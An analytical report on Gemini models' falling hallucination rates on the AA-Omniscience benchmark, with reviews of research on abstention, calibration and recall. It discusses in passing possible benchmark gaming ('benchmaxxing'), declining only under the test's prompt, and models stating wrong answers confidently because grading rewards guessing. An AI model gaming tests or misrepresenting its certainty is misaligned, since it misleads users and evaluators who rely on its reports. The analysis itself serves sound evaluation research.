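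By March, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro with an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 55% and 33. The share of wrong answers therefore fell from about 40% to about 22%, or from 2,406 to roughly 1,320 of 6,000 questions. Right answers fell from 3,354 to roughly 3,300, and the number of questions that the model declined or got partly right rose from 240 to roughly 1,380.

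Gemini 3 Pro had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro by getting more questions right, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro by getting fewer wrong. In April, Gemini 3.1 Pro still had the highest net score on Jackson and colleagues' website, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 26 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 20. GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate, at 57%, but it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. Google was not the first developer to reduce the hallucination rate, and the lowest rate in the April results was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20.

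### Did Gemini 3.1 Pro decline the right questions?

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 22% of all questions wrong, down from 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, while its accuracy stayed nearly the same, at 55% compared with 56%. It must have declined mostly where it would have been wrong. If Gemini 3 Pro had cut its wrong answers to 22% by declining at random, it would have withheld about 45% of its answers, right and wrong alike, and its accuracy would have fallen to about 31%.

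Gemini 3.1 Pro declined or partly answered about 1,140 more questions than Gemini 3 Pro. It gave about 1,090 fewer wrong answers and about 50 fewer right ones. If it had declined questions at random, it would have lost about 660 right answers.

These net figures could hide changes in both directions. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have recalled facts that Gemini 3 Pro could not, and declined other questions that Gemini 3 Pro got right. But extra knowledge doesn't make it plausible that Gemini 3.1 Pro declined questions at random. It was right on about 71% of the questions it answered (55 of every 77, leaving out partly correct answers). If it had declined at random, it would also have known about 71% of the questions it declined, and could have scored about 71% by answering everything. In early September 2026, more than six months later, the highest accuracy on Jackson and colleagues' website was still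 67%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

The model still gave about 1,320 wrong answers after the prompt had invited it to decline, or one for every 2.5 right ones.

### A contrary result from The Decoder

The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports both the fall in the hallucination rate and a result from the site's own fact-checking test. In initial runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified only about a quarter of the statements it received, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro, which The Decoder already considered weak at this. The site found Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 much better.

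The result is hard to weigh because The Decoder does not give the number of statements or say whether the models could search the web. The task also differs from AA-Omniscience, where a model does well by withholding answers it is unsure of. A fact-checker has to judge every statement, and a more cautious model might leave more of them unverified, so both results could come from the same change in behaviour. Alternatively, Gemini 3.1 Pro may be poor at checking claims against sources, which AA-Omniscience does not test. Either way, the fall from 88% to 50% does not show an improvement in every kind of factual work.

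### The later Flash models

Google's cheaper Flash line improved next. Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available on 19 May 2026. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that collected early independent tests, reports that its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate was 61%, 31 points below that of Gemini 3 Flash. The blog gives no accuracy figure, so the number of wrong answers is unknown. If Gemini 3.5 Flash kept its predecessor's accuracy of 54%, it answered about 28% of the questions wrongly, compared with 42% for Gemini 3 Flash.

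Google released Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 Flash over the following months and 3.8 Flash in September. Its official model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), describes 3.8 Flash as a further development of 3.7 Flash, with gains in software engineering and in office work done with tools. Artificial Analysis' report on the first Gemini 4 model compares it with 3.8 Flash on overall score but not on hallucination rate, and it is unclear whether the Flash line's hallucination rate kept falling after May.

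### Gemini 4 Argon

Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 4 Argon on the original AA-Omniscience before Google made the model generally available. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 30 September 2026) reports an accuracy of 50%, a hallucination rate of 15% and a net score of 42. The table compares the model with earlier Gemini models and two OpenAI models, the flagship GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy and the columns for wrong answers and for partly correct or declined questions are calculated from the published figures.

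| Model | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers (%) | Partly correct or declined (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 | 91 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 50 | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 | 15 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51 | 43 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 20 | 18 | 54 | 42 |

In August, between the tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its grader at the time, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 55% both before and after the change, so the new grader probably had little effect on this comparison. The change also means that no Google model marked Argon's answers.

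Argon's rate was the lowest of any model that scored 45 or more on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the firm's weighted average of many tests. Weak models can have lower rates. In early September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the test, at 1%.

Argon's accuracy is still five points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's, or about 300 fewer correct answers, but it also gave about 860 fewer wrong answers. One possible explanation is that Argon retains about as many facts as Gemini 3.1 Pro but requires more confidence before it answers. In that case, it declined about 1,160 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro would have answered, about 26% of them correctly. A guess with a 26% chance of being right loses points on average under the net score, so Argon would have been right to decline. F1, which penalizes guessing less, also rises slightly, from about 62% to 63%. Argon did worse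 on only one of the five measures, plain accuracy.

Argon may also retain fewer facts. Google has not disclosed the size of either model, and accuracy tends to rise with size. A test that tells models to guess whenever they are unsure would separate the two explanations, because Argon would recover its missing right answers only if it had been withholding them out of caution.

Argon and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same net score. Out of every 100 questions, Astra gets about 13 more right than Argon, but also about 11 more wrong. Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

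| Model | Half a point off | One point off | Two points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 33 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46 | 42 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 43 | 24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 42 | 22 |

Argon scores higher than Astra when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.1 points. Astra is the better source of suggestions for someone who will check every answer. Argon suits a user who cannot check, since about 87% of the answers it gave were right, compared with about 77% of Astra's.

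### Version 1.1 of the test

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the 6,000-question test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed questions that most models answered correctly, along with the 600 it had published with the original test. It also added new questions and corrected ones that were ambiguous or contained errors. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

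Removing easy questions that a model got right lowers its accuracy and net score but doesn't change its hallucination rate. On the original test, Argon got about 3,000 questions right and 460 wrong, and declined or partly answered the other 2,540. If 2,000 of the questions it got right were removed, its accuracy would fall from 50% to 25% and its net score from 42 to 14, even though the model was the same. Its hallucination rate would stay at 15%.

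At the start of November, Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' new *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon, the larger release that followed Argon, had the second lowest, at 11%, and the highest net score, 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

### Why did Argon's rate fall from 15% to 4%?

Artificial Analysis does not explain the fall. It used GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader both times, so a change of grader is not the cause. Removing saturated questions cannot explain much of the fall either, because it leaves the hallucination rate unchanged. Correcting faulty questions is a more likely cause. If a question's reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, and this affects a careful model much more than a careless one. Argon had only 460 wrong answers, so faulty questions would make up a larger share of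 them.

If faulty questions were the whole explanation, they would have to account for about 350 of Argon's 460 wrong answers on the original test, or about 6% of the 6,000 questions. Wei and colleagues estimated a rate of about 3% for SimpleQA, so 6% is high but not absurd for questions that an automated agent wrote.

Claude Fable 5.1's results allow a rough check, because Artificial Analysis published its accuracy and net score on both versions of the test. Between the original and version 1.1, its accuracy rose from 67% to 68% and its net score from 43 to 46, so its hallucination rate fell from about 73% to 69%. Removing 350 faulty questions from Fable's wrong answers on the original test would have lowered its rate to about 67%. The published scores are whole numbers, so the agreement is loose. Still, the check shows that corrections on this scale could cut Argon's rate by nearly three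 quarters while barely changing that of a model that guesses often.

The new questions may also have made a difference, if they make it easier for models to detect that they lack the answer. Removing the easy questions should have lowered Fable's accuracy, but it rose slightly, so something in the new set suited it. Google could also have changed Argon between the September test and its general release on 13 October. Nobody outside the two companies can separate these causes without the questions that Artificial Analysis removed.

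### Gemini 4 Carbon

A net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% imply that Carbon got about 58% or 59% of the questions right, answered under 5% wrongly, and declined or partly answered the rest. When it committed to an answer, it was right about 93% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right but about 22% wrong.

Carbon's score of 54 is short of 100 mostly because it declined some questions or answered them only in part, which does not mislead anyone. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes the score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable at recalling facts. Carbon has the highest net score but a higher hallucination rate than Argon, although the article's headline presents it as the model least likely to hallucinate.

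Argon answered at most roughly 49% of the version 1.1 questions correctly, since its hallucination rate was 4% and its net score could not have exceeded 46 without placing it in the top three. Carbon's accuracy was therefore at least nine points higher, though its rate of wrong answers was also somewhat higher. Carbon may retain more facts or reason for longer. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about new models, quotes Google's description of Argon as faster than Carbon and using fewer tokens per turn.

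Google added two more models in November. According to Willison, Gemini 4 Hydrogen is the cheapest of the family, serves free users, and will power the AI features in Google Search. Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November, and Artificial Analysis found that it scored slightly higher than Carbon on the overall index and cost about 17% less per task. Google's table introducing the range, which Willison reproduces, compares Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen on quality, price and speed. It has no row for hallucination and omits Argon, the model with the lowest hallucination rate. A figure for Hydrogen would matter to far more people than Argon's, since they will encounter Hydrogen in ordinary searches.

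### What Google has said about training

Google has described the training of these models only in general terms. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Google fine-tuned Gemini 3.1 Pro by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The training data covered multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. None of this concerns factual recall or when to decline to answer. The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for further details.

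The test results suggest that later training taught Gemini 3.1 Pro to decline more often, while its stored knowledge stayed much the same. Its price was the same as Gemini 3 Pro's and its accuracy was almost the same, so it probably had not learned many new facts. It also used only about 2% more tokens on Artificial Analysis' full set of tests, so it probably did not reason at much greater length, although a total across ten tests could hide a change on this one.

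Google has described how Gemini 4 behaves, but not how it trained the model to behave this way. According to Tom's Hardware, Google says Carbon reduces unsupported claims in its responses by twice as much as Argon did. Google also says that when Carbon cannot complete an action, it reports this instead of inventing a result, and that it raises discrepancies with the user more readily, which cut overreach by 26%. These are Google's own measurements, and they mostly concern tasks in which the model acts for the user. They are consistent with the low rates on AA-Omniscience.

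### Could Google have tuned its models to this test?

Training on the test itself does not explain the drop in wrong answers. A model that had memorised the answers would have got more questions right, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy did not rise and Argon's fell.

Artificial Analysis checks for leaks by comparing models' scores on the published questions with their scores on the private ones. When it launched version 1.1, the two sets of net scores had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models, and the average model scored 0.2 points lower on the published questions. The firm had replaced the old published questions, and models released before October can hardly have trained on the new ones. The close match shows that the two groups of questions are about equally hard, and it gives a baseline for spotting leaks in later models. An average over 86 models could also hide one that had trained on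 the published questions.

The comparison would miss another kind of tuning. A developer could write its own expert questions, put the same invitation to admit ignorance in front of them, and reward the model for declining whenever it was likely to be wrong. The model would then do equally well on public, private and new questions. Whether that counts as gaming the test depends partly on definition, since the test is meant to encourage models to decline when unsure. It would be a problem if the model did so only with this kind of prompt.

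Google has a reason to care about the hallucination rate because it counts toward the Artificial Analysis index, the measure of quality in the table that Willison reproduces. The table gives scores of 60 for Carbon, 61 for Neon and 54 for Hydrogen. Version 5.0.1 of the index gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 15%, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. In June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), the weights were 8% and 4%.

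At the index's current weights, cutting the hallucination rate from 50% to 11% adds nearly two points. When Google announced Carbon, it led Claude Opus 5.5 by one point, 59 to 58. With a 50% hallucination rate and everything else unchanged, Carbon would have come second.

The weights also determine when a guess pays. Let *A* be a model's accuracy and *h* its hallucination rate, both as fractions, and *q* the chance that a guess is right. The guess adds *q* to the number of right answers on average, but it pushes the hallucination rate up whether it is right or wrong. With accuracy weighted twice as heavily as the rate, a guess raises the index only if

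$$q > \frac{1}{3 - 2A - h}$$

On the original test's figures, the threshold is about 54% for Argon, 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and slightly above 100% for Gemini 3 Pro, whose hallucination rate was so high that replacing an abstention with a correct answer would have slightly lowered its index score. All three thresholds are higher than the 50% that applies to the net score, so a developer tuning for the index has good reason to teach its model to decline to answer. The June weights had the same two-to-one ratio and so the same thresholds. The hallucination rate has a small effect compared with the rest of the index, however. Argon scored 53 on the overall index in September and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30. At the June weights, Argon's lower hallucination rate accounts for about 1.4 of those 23 points.

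Artificial Analysis also has ties to Google. Google DeepMind gave it access to Gemini 3.1 Pro before the release, and in November 2026 the two jointly launched a benchmark for work with complex visual files. Firms that test models often get early access, and a partnership on another benchmark does not change how GPT-5.6 Luna grades short answers. A second test by an unconnected group would still be useful.

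### Other closed-book tests

The one such result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is much less flattering. When Epoch AI gave the model the SimpleQA Verified questions with no instructions, it declined only 2% of them. Unless its accuracy was above 80%, it gave wrong answers to at least 90% of the questions it did not get right. On AA-Omniscience, where the prompt invites the model to admit ignorance, that share was 50%. The two tests use different questions, but the difference in prompts probably matters more. The invitation seems to have had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro but a large one on the newer model, so Google may have changed how strongly the model responds to it. A user who asks Gemini 3.1 Pro a question without any instructions might see few of the abstentions that lowered its rate on AA-Omniscience.

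It is not known whether this also holds for Gemini 4. Epoch AI's newer results cannot answer this question because it has been telling models to guess since August 2026, before Argon appeared. Google's own closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, would be suitable because its prompt and questions differ from those of AA-Omniscience, but Cheng and colleagues' published results end with Gemini 3 Pro.

Artificial Analysis also runs HLE-Diamond without tools. This revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam is half reasoning and half knowledge, and it makes up 10% of the firm's index. The test counts only right answers, so wrong guesses aren't penalized. Its prompt requires every model to state how confident it is in each answer. Those percentages would show whether Argon and Carbon are less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, but the firm reports only accuracy, for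 the whole set and for each half.

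## Why accuracy can rise while abstention does not

On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3 Pro answered 17 more questions per 100 correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was no more likely to decline a question it could not answer. Many language models show this pattern, and researchers have offered three explanations. Developers may train models towards tests that reward guessing, models may be poor at telling their wrong answers from their right ones, or they may have stored the missing facts but fail to retrieve them. Google's next models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, help to test these explanations because they gave far fewer wrong answers while losing few right ones.

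### Why pretraining leaves some errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace wrong answers to both stages of training. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

In pretraining, a model learns to give each piece of text a probability that matches how often it occurs. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors at all, and show that the model will still generate some. Their argument turns generation into a sorting task. Take a set *V* of valid statements and a set *E* of plausible but false ones. Mix statements from the training text with an equal number drawn at random from *E*, and use the model to sort them. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the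 number of statements in *E*. Let err be the probability that the model itself generates a false statement, and err<sub>iiv</sub> the share of statements it sorts wrongly (iiv stands for "is it valid"). Then

$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the training text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

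The bound follows from counting the sorting mistakes. Half of the mixture is training text and half is errors, so twice the sorting error is the share of training text below the threshold plus the share of *E* above it. The model generates each false statement above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, so the share of *E* above the threshold is no larger than the probability that the model generates one of those statements. The model's output falls below the threshold as often as training text does, give or take δ. Valid statements below the threshold make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's total output, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest of the output below the threshold is false. Adding the probabilities of false output above and below the threshold gives the bound.

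A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.5%. If δ is negligible and the model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements, it must generate a wrong birthday at least about 19.5% of the time.

Birthdays also can't be inferred from patterns, since nothing else about a person reveals the date. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate on facts like these is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

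A model that always says "I don't know" can avoid errors without violating the bound, because its δ would be large. Pretraining does not produce such a model because it tends to shrink δ. Whenever δ is not zero, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would fit the training text better. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a program with a fixed database of answers and a calculator could decline all other questions and never err.

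On this argument, more parameters or better training can lower the sorting error and so reduce wrong answers, but nothing in pretraining pushes a model to decline the questions it still misses. That has to come from post-training.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often discourages models from abstaining. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, a model can expect a higher score from guessing than from abstaining, however unsure it is. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up details. If a developer tunes a model to do well on tests like these, adding one test for hallucination will not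 change much.

Google's choice of headline figures fits this account. When it announced Gemini 3 Pro, it gave the model's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, and accuracy is also the main measure on FACTS Parametric. The scores of other companies' models fit too. The Decoder reports that when Gemini 3 Pro came out, only four of the 40 models Artificial Analysis had tested had a net score above zero, the score of a model that declines every question. Most developers had evidently not been training for the net score.

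The timing also suggests that the test may have influenced Google. Artificial Analysis published it just before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, too late to affect that model. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much lower hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis now counts that rate towards its overall index, so the incentive to score well on benchmarks may explain both the earlier guessing and the later caution. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* cites a Bloomberg report in which two sources think Argon may suffer from "benchmaxxing", in which engineers raise test scores at the expense of the product. Google has not disclosed whether it changed what it rewards in training.

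The incentives account does not by itself explain why abstention rates differ between developers, who all face the same public tests. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about two thirds of the questions on SimpleQA Verified, while Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 1%. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but Anthropic's models show that a developer can choose to discourage it.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. (For a threshold of 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) Testers could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model answers fewer of them, and more accurately, as the threshold rises.

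Epoch AI in effect tested a threshold of zero by telling models that wrong answers carried no penalty, and the models almost stopped declining questions. Models evidently respond to stated penalties, at least when the change favours guessing. The AA-Omniscience prompt invites models to decline but doesn't mention that a wrong answer loses a point, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure to decline does not show how it would have behaved if it had known about the penalty.

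Incentives can explain why a model answers despite low confidence, but they do not make its confidence accurate. If a model's confidence predicts its errors poorly, rewarding abstention will also lead it to withhold many correct answers.

### How much does caution cost?

Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models storing more facts, and little from models getting better at recognising which facts they lack. Accuracy and attempted accuracy on FACTS Parametric both rose by 13 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, which fits this account well. Yona and colleagues conjecture that the imbalance will be hard to correct because a model's confidence only weakly separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

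Yona and colleagues support this with published values of the AUROC, which measures this separation. Most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues, who measured confidence by sampling several answers and checking how far they agreed in meaning, averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. Savage and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. Kang and colleagues got 0.68 to 0.72 from GPT-4o-mini when it wrote biographies, a task that Yona and colleagues consider closest to answering questions about obscure facts. Yona and colleagues also cite Joglekar and colleagues, who trained models to confess misconduct. The models learned to report deliberate safety violations but not hallucinations, perhaps because they had no internal signal that those answers were false.

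In their simulation, a model that got 75 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong abstained until only 5 wrong answers remained. At an AUROC of 0.71, this also removed 52% of the right answers, leaving 36. At an AUROC of 0.85, it removed about 28%, leaving 54.

Two bell curves of equal width, one for the confidence of right answers and one for wrong answers, closely reproduce these losses (52% and 27%). With these curves, the loss depends on the share of wrong answers to be removed, here four fifths, and not on how many there were at the start, so the simulation can be compared with Gemini.

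### From Gemini 3 Pro to Argon

On the original AA-Omniscience, Argon gave 81% fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, almost the same reduction as in the simulation. The share of attempted answers that were wrong was about 42% for Gemini 3 Pro and 13% for Argon. Argon also gave 11% fewer right answers, or 7% fewer when compared with Gemini 3 Pro's lower launch figure.

If Argon had lost 52% or 28% of correct answers, as in the simulations, its accuracy would have been about 27% or 40%, but it was 50%. If Argon were just Gemini 3 Pro with a rule for declining doubtful questions, its confidence would need an AUROC above 0.9, well outside the published range. The same calculation gives more than 0.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It gives 0.77 for OpenAI's change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, which removed about a third of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones.

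The comparison is not decisive, however, because Argon is a different model and may recall facts that Gemini 3 Pro could not. Those extra right answers would offset some of the right answers Argon withheld. How well its confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones depends on how many questions it would get right if it had to answer all of them, and nobody has published that number. For each possible value, the table uses the same bell curves to show the AUROC Argon would need to end up with 50% right and just under 8% wrong. The table ignores partly correct answers.

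| Argon's accuracy if it answered every question | AUROC it would need |
|---|---|
| 56% (Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy) | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.90 |
| 66% | 0.85 |
| 70% | 0.81 |
| 77% | 0.72 |

A potential accuracy of 66% is believable, since Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67% on the same test and Tom's Hardware describes Argon as a large model. Argon's confidence would then be at the top of the published range. The lower published values are much harder to reconcile with the result, because a value of 0.72 would require a potential accuracy ten points above the best score on record. Argon therefore separates its right and wrong answers unusually well, knows considerably more than Gemini 3 Pro, or does some of both.

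Even in the middle case, Argon loses correct answers in the way Yona and colleagues describe. With a potential accuracy of 66%, it would withhold 16 right answers in every 100 questions, about a quarter of those it could have given.

There are other reasons not to treat 0.85 as a ceiling. The published values mostly come from older models and other kinds of question, and AUROC depends on the questions. If a test mixes facts that a model knows well with facts it has rarely seen, the model's confidence will separate them more easily than on a test where every question is borderline. More reasoning may also raise AUROC. Argon uses about 62,000 output tokens per task in the Artificial Analysis index, against 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware. That average covers many kinds of work and does not show whether Argon uses the extra tokens to check its memory.

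### Hedged answers as an alternative to abstaining

Yona and colleagues suggest that a model can avoid losing right answers by giving its doubtful answers and marking them as doubtful. They would use "hallucination" only for errors that a model states with confidence. Under this approach, Argon would have given the 16 right answers it withheld in the middle case above, along with about 26 wrong ones, all marked as doubtful.

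The warning is useful only if it varies with the model's actual uncertainty about each answer, which Yona and colleagues define by how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. They call this match *faithful uncertainty*. They think it is more attainable than eliminating errors, because the model's wording only has to match its own uncertainty, whether or not the answer is correct. They concede that current models are far from achieving this and usually sound confident even when their repeated answers conflict.

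Abstention is hard to teach with a fixed set of training examples. If developers write examples in which the right response is "I'm not certain", some will be wrong for any given model, since it may well be able to answer correctly. The model then learns to express doubt it does not have. It may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure, regardless of how uncertain the model is.

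Yona and colleagues answer the objection that people prefer decisive answers by noting that a model can hedge only the date or line of code it doubts. A harder problem is that hedges help the reader only as far as the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.71, many right answers would carry warnings and many wrong ones would not. Yona and colleagues accept that confident mistakes would remain, and look to better knowledge to reduce them.

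Current closed-book tests would not reward a model for flagging its doubtful answers. SimpleQA's grader marks a hedged wrong name as wrong, and the AA-Omniscience prompt tells models to give only the answer. A model that flagged every doubtful answer would therefore have the same hallucination rate as one that guessed without flagging any.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

Both accounts so far treat a missed question as a gap in what the model knows. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), a paper by researchers at Google and the Technion in Israel, tests this assumption. It distinguishes facts a model never stored (the empty shelves) from facts it has stored but cannot recall (the lost keys). For example, a model may correctly say that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band played its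 first show there.

The study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. To test whether a model has *encoded* a fact, it gives the model the source passage up to the point where the answer appears and has it either complete the sentence or answer a question. The model passes if more than half of its gradable responses are right on at least one of these two tasks. To test whether the model *knows* the fact, the study removes the passage and asks four questions, two in the direction of the source text and two in reverse. The two questions in each direction are worded differently, and the model must pass all four. The study tested 13 models, with and without a reasoning step called thinking, and sampled eight responses to every question.

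Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking. On these facts, recall failures were much more common than encoding failures.

The failures are concentrated on obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared obscure facts, taken from the fifth of pages with the fewest views, with popular facts, taken from the fifth with the most. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but without thinking it could recall only 63.3% of the encoded obscure facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Thinking raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for the obscure facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. Models also did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, except when they could pick the answer from a list.

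The definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a model needs to succeed on only one of two tasks to count as having stored a fact but on all four questions to count as knowing it. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would pass all four only 66% of the time. The chances are surely related when the questions concern the same fact, so the true effect is smaller, but failing a single awkward question is enough to make a stored fact count as a recall failure. The passage may also help the model infer an answer it never stored, although the team tried to exclude guessable answers. The facts all come from Wikipedia, so the figures are weak evidence about the court cases and software versions in AA-Omniscience, many of which are probably rarer in training data.

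This last point helps reconcile the study with Yona and colleagues' claim that models have improved mainly by storing more facts. Gal Yona is an author of both papers. A model can store nearly all the facts in Wikipedia and still be limited mainly by storage on more obscure material. In Google's small open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while failures of recall made up a growing share of errors.

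The study supports the suggestion from the FACTS Parametric results that Gemini 3 Pro may have done better by retrieving more of what both generations had learned. Calderon and colleagues leave "I don't know" responses out of their calculations, so the study does not directly explain the lack of abstentions. But if a model has stored nearly every fact it is asked about, whether a fact is stored indicates almost nothing about whether the answer is right. To decide when to abstain, the model would have to judge whether each attempt at retrieval had worked.

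Thinking makes it harder to reward a model for judging when to abstain. In models built to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they had not stored. A model that gives up early misses many answers it could have found, so developers who want accuracy have good reason to train it to persist. But persisting mostly fails when the model never stored the fact, and the model may still give an answer. This fits the earlier experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted more questions and gave more wrong answers with a larger thinking budget.

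The recall explanation is weakest for the later models. Better retrieval would raise accuracy, but Argon's accuracy fell, and what mainly changed was how often it declined to answer.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A developer who wants a model to decline the right questions could train it to predict its own accuracy. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) reports this experiment on ten small open-weight models from companies including Alibaba, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. The models answered multiple-choice questions from science exams, medical exams and arithmetic without reasoning first. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct option. They then trained a copy of the model, with a small added component that outputs a number between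 0 and 1, to predict that probability before answering.

The study tested models on topics held back from training, so a model trained on some medical specialties faced questions from others. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on the held-back topics was 0.73, and it improved for every model and dataset. Part of the increase may come from the change in method, since the untrained models stated a number and the trained ones used the added component.

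What the models had learned depended on the questions. Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with accuracy and with *output consistency*, which measures how far a model concentrates on one option, whether or not it is the right one. With *M* options and an entropy *H* (a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are), consistency is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

A model that assigns 97% probability to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 1%. The two measures agree on most questions, because a competent model usually puts most of its probability on the right answer. They diverge when a model is confident in a wrong answer, and those errors matter most here.

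On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, the confidence of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medical questions from new specialties, it correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and the model was often highly confident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also tracked consistency instead of accuracy when they were tested on science or medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence was closer to consistency and further from accuracy the less a question resembled the training material.

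Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to an outside observer who has watched the model take a test and learned where it does badly. That knowledge does not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. Consistency tracking is more like reading one's own state. It appeared earlier in training and did carry over, but it cannot detect errors the model makes consistently. These findings support Yona and colleagues' view that a model can learn to report its own uncertainty, and also their doubts that it can learn to detect all its mistakes.

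The models in this experiment are far smaller than Gemini, the researchers tested only multiple-choice recall, and the trained copies could predict their accuracy but no longer answer the questions. The results still suggest two ways Google could have lowered Argon's hallucination rate. It could have taught the model to decline when its candidate answers disagree, which should help on any subject. Or it could have trained the model on many expert questions like those in AA-Omniscience, so it learned which topics it tends to get wrong. The second method would help less on questions unlike those in training.

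Repeated sampling would help tell the two apart. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions, and anyone with access to Argon could ask it each one many times, with an instruction to guess. If Argon had learned to decline when its answers disagree, its guesses would vary on the questions it normally declines, and its remaining errors would mostly be wrong answers that it repeats. If it also declined questions on which it keeps giving the same wrong answer, it would have learned something about its own accuracy that the consistency of its answers doesn't reveal.
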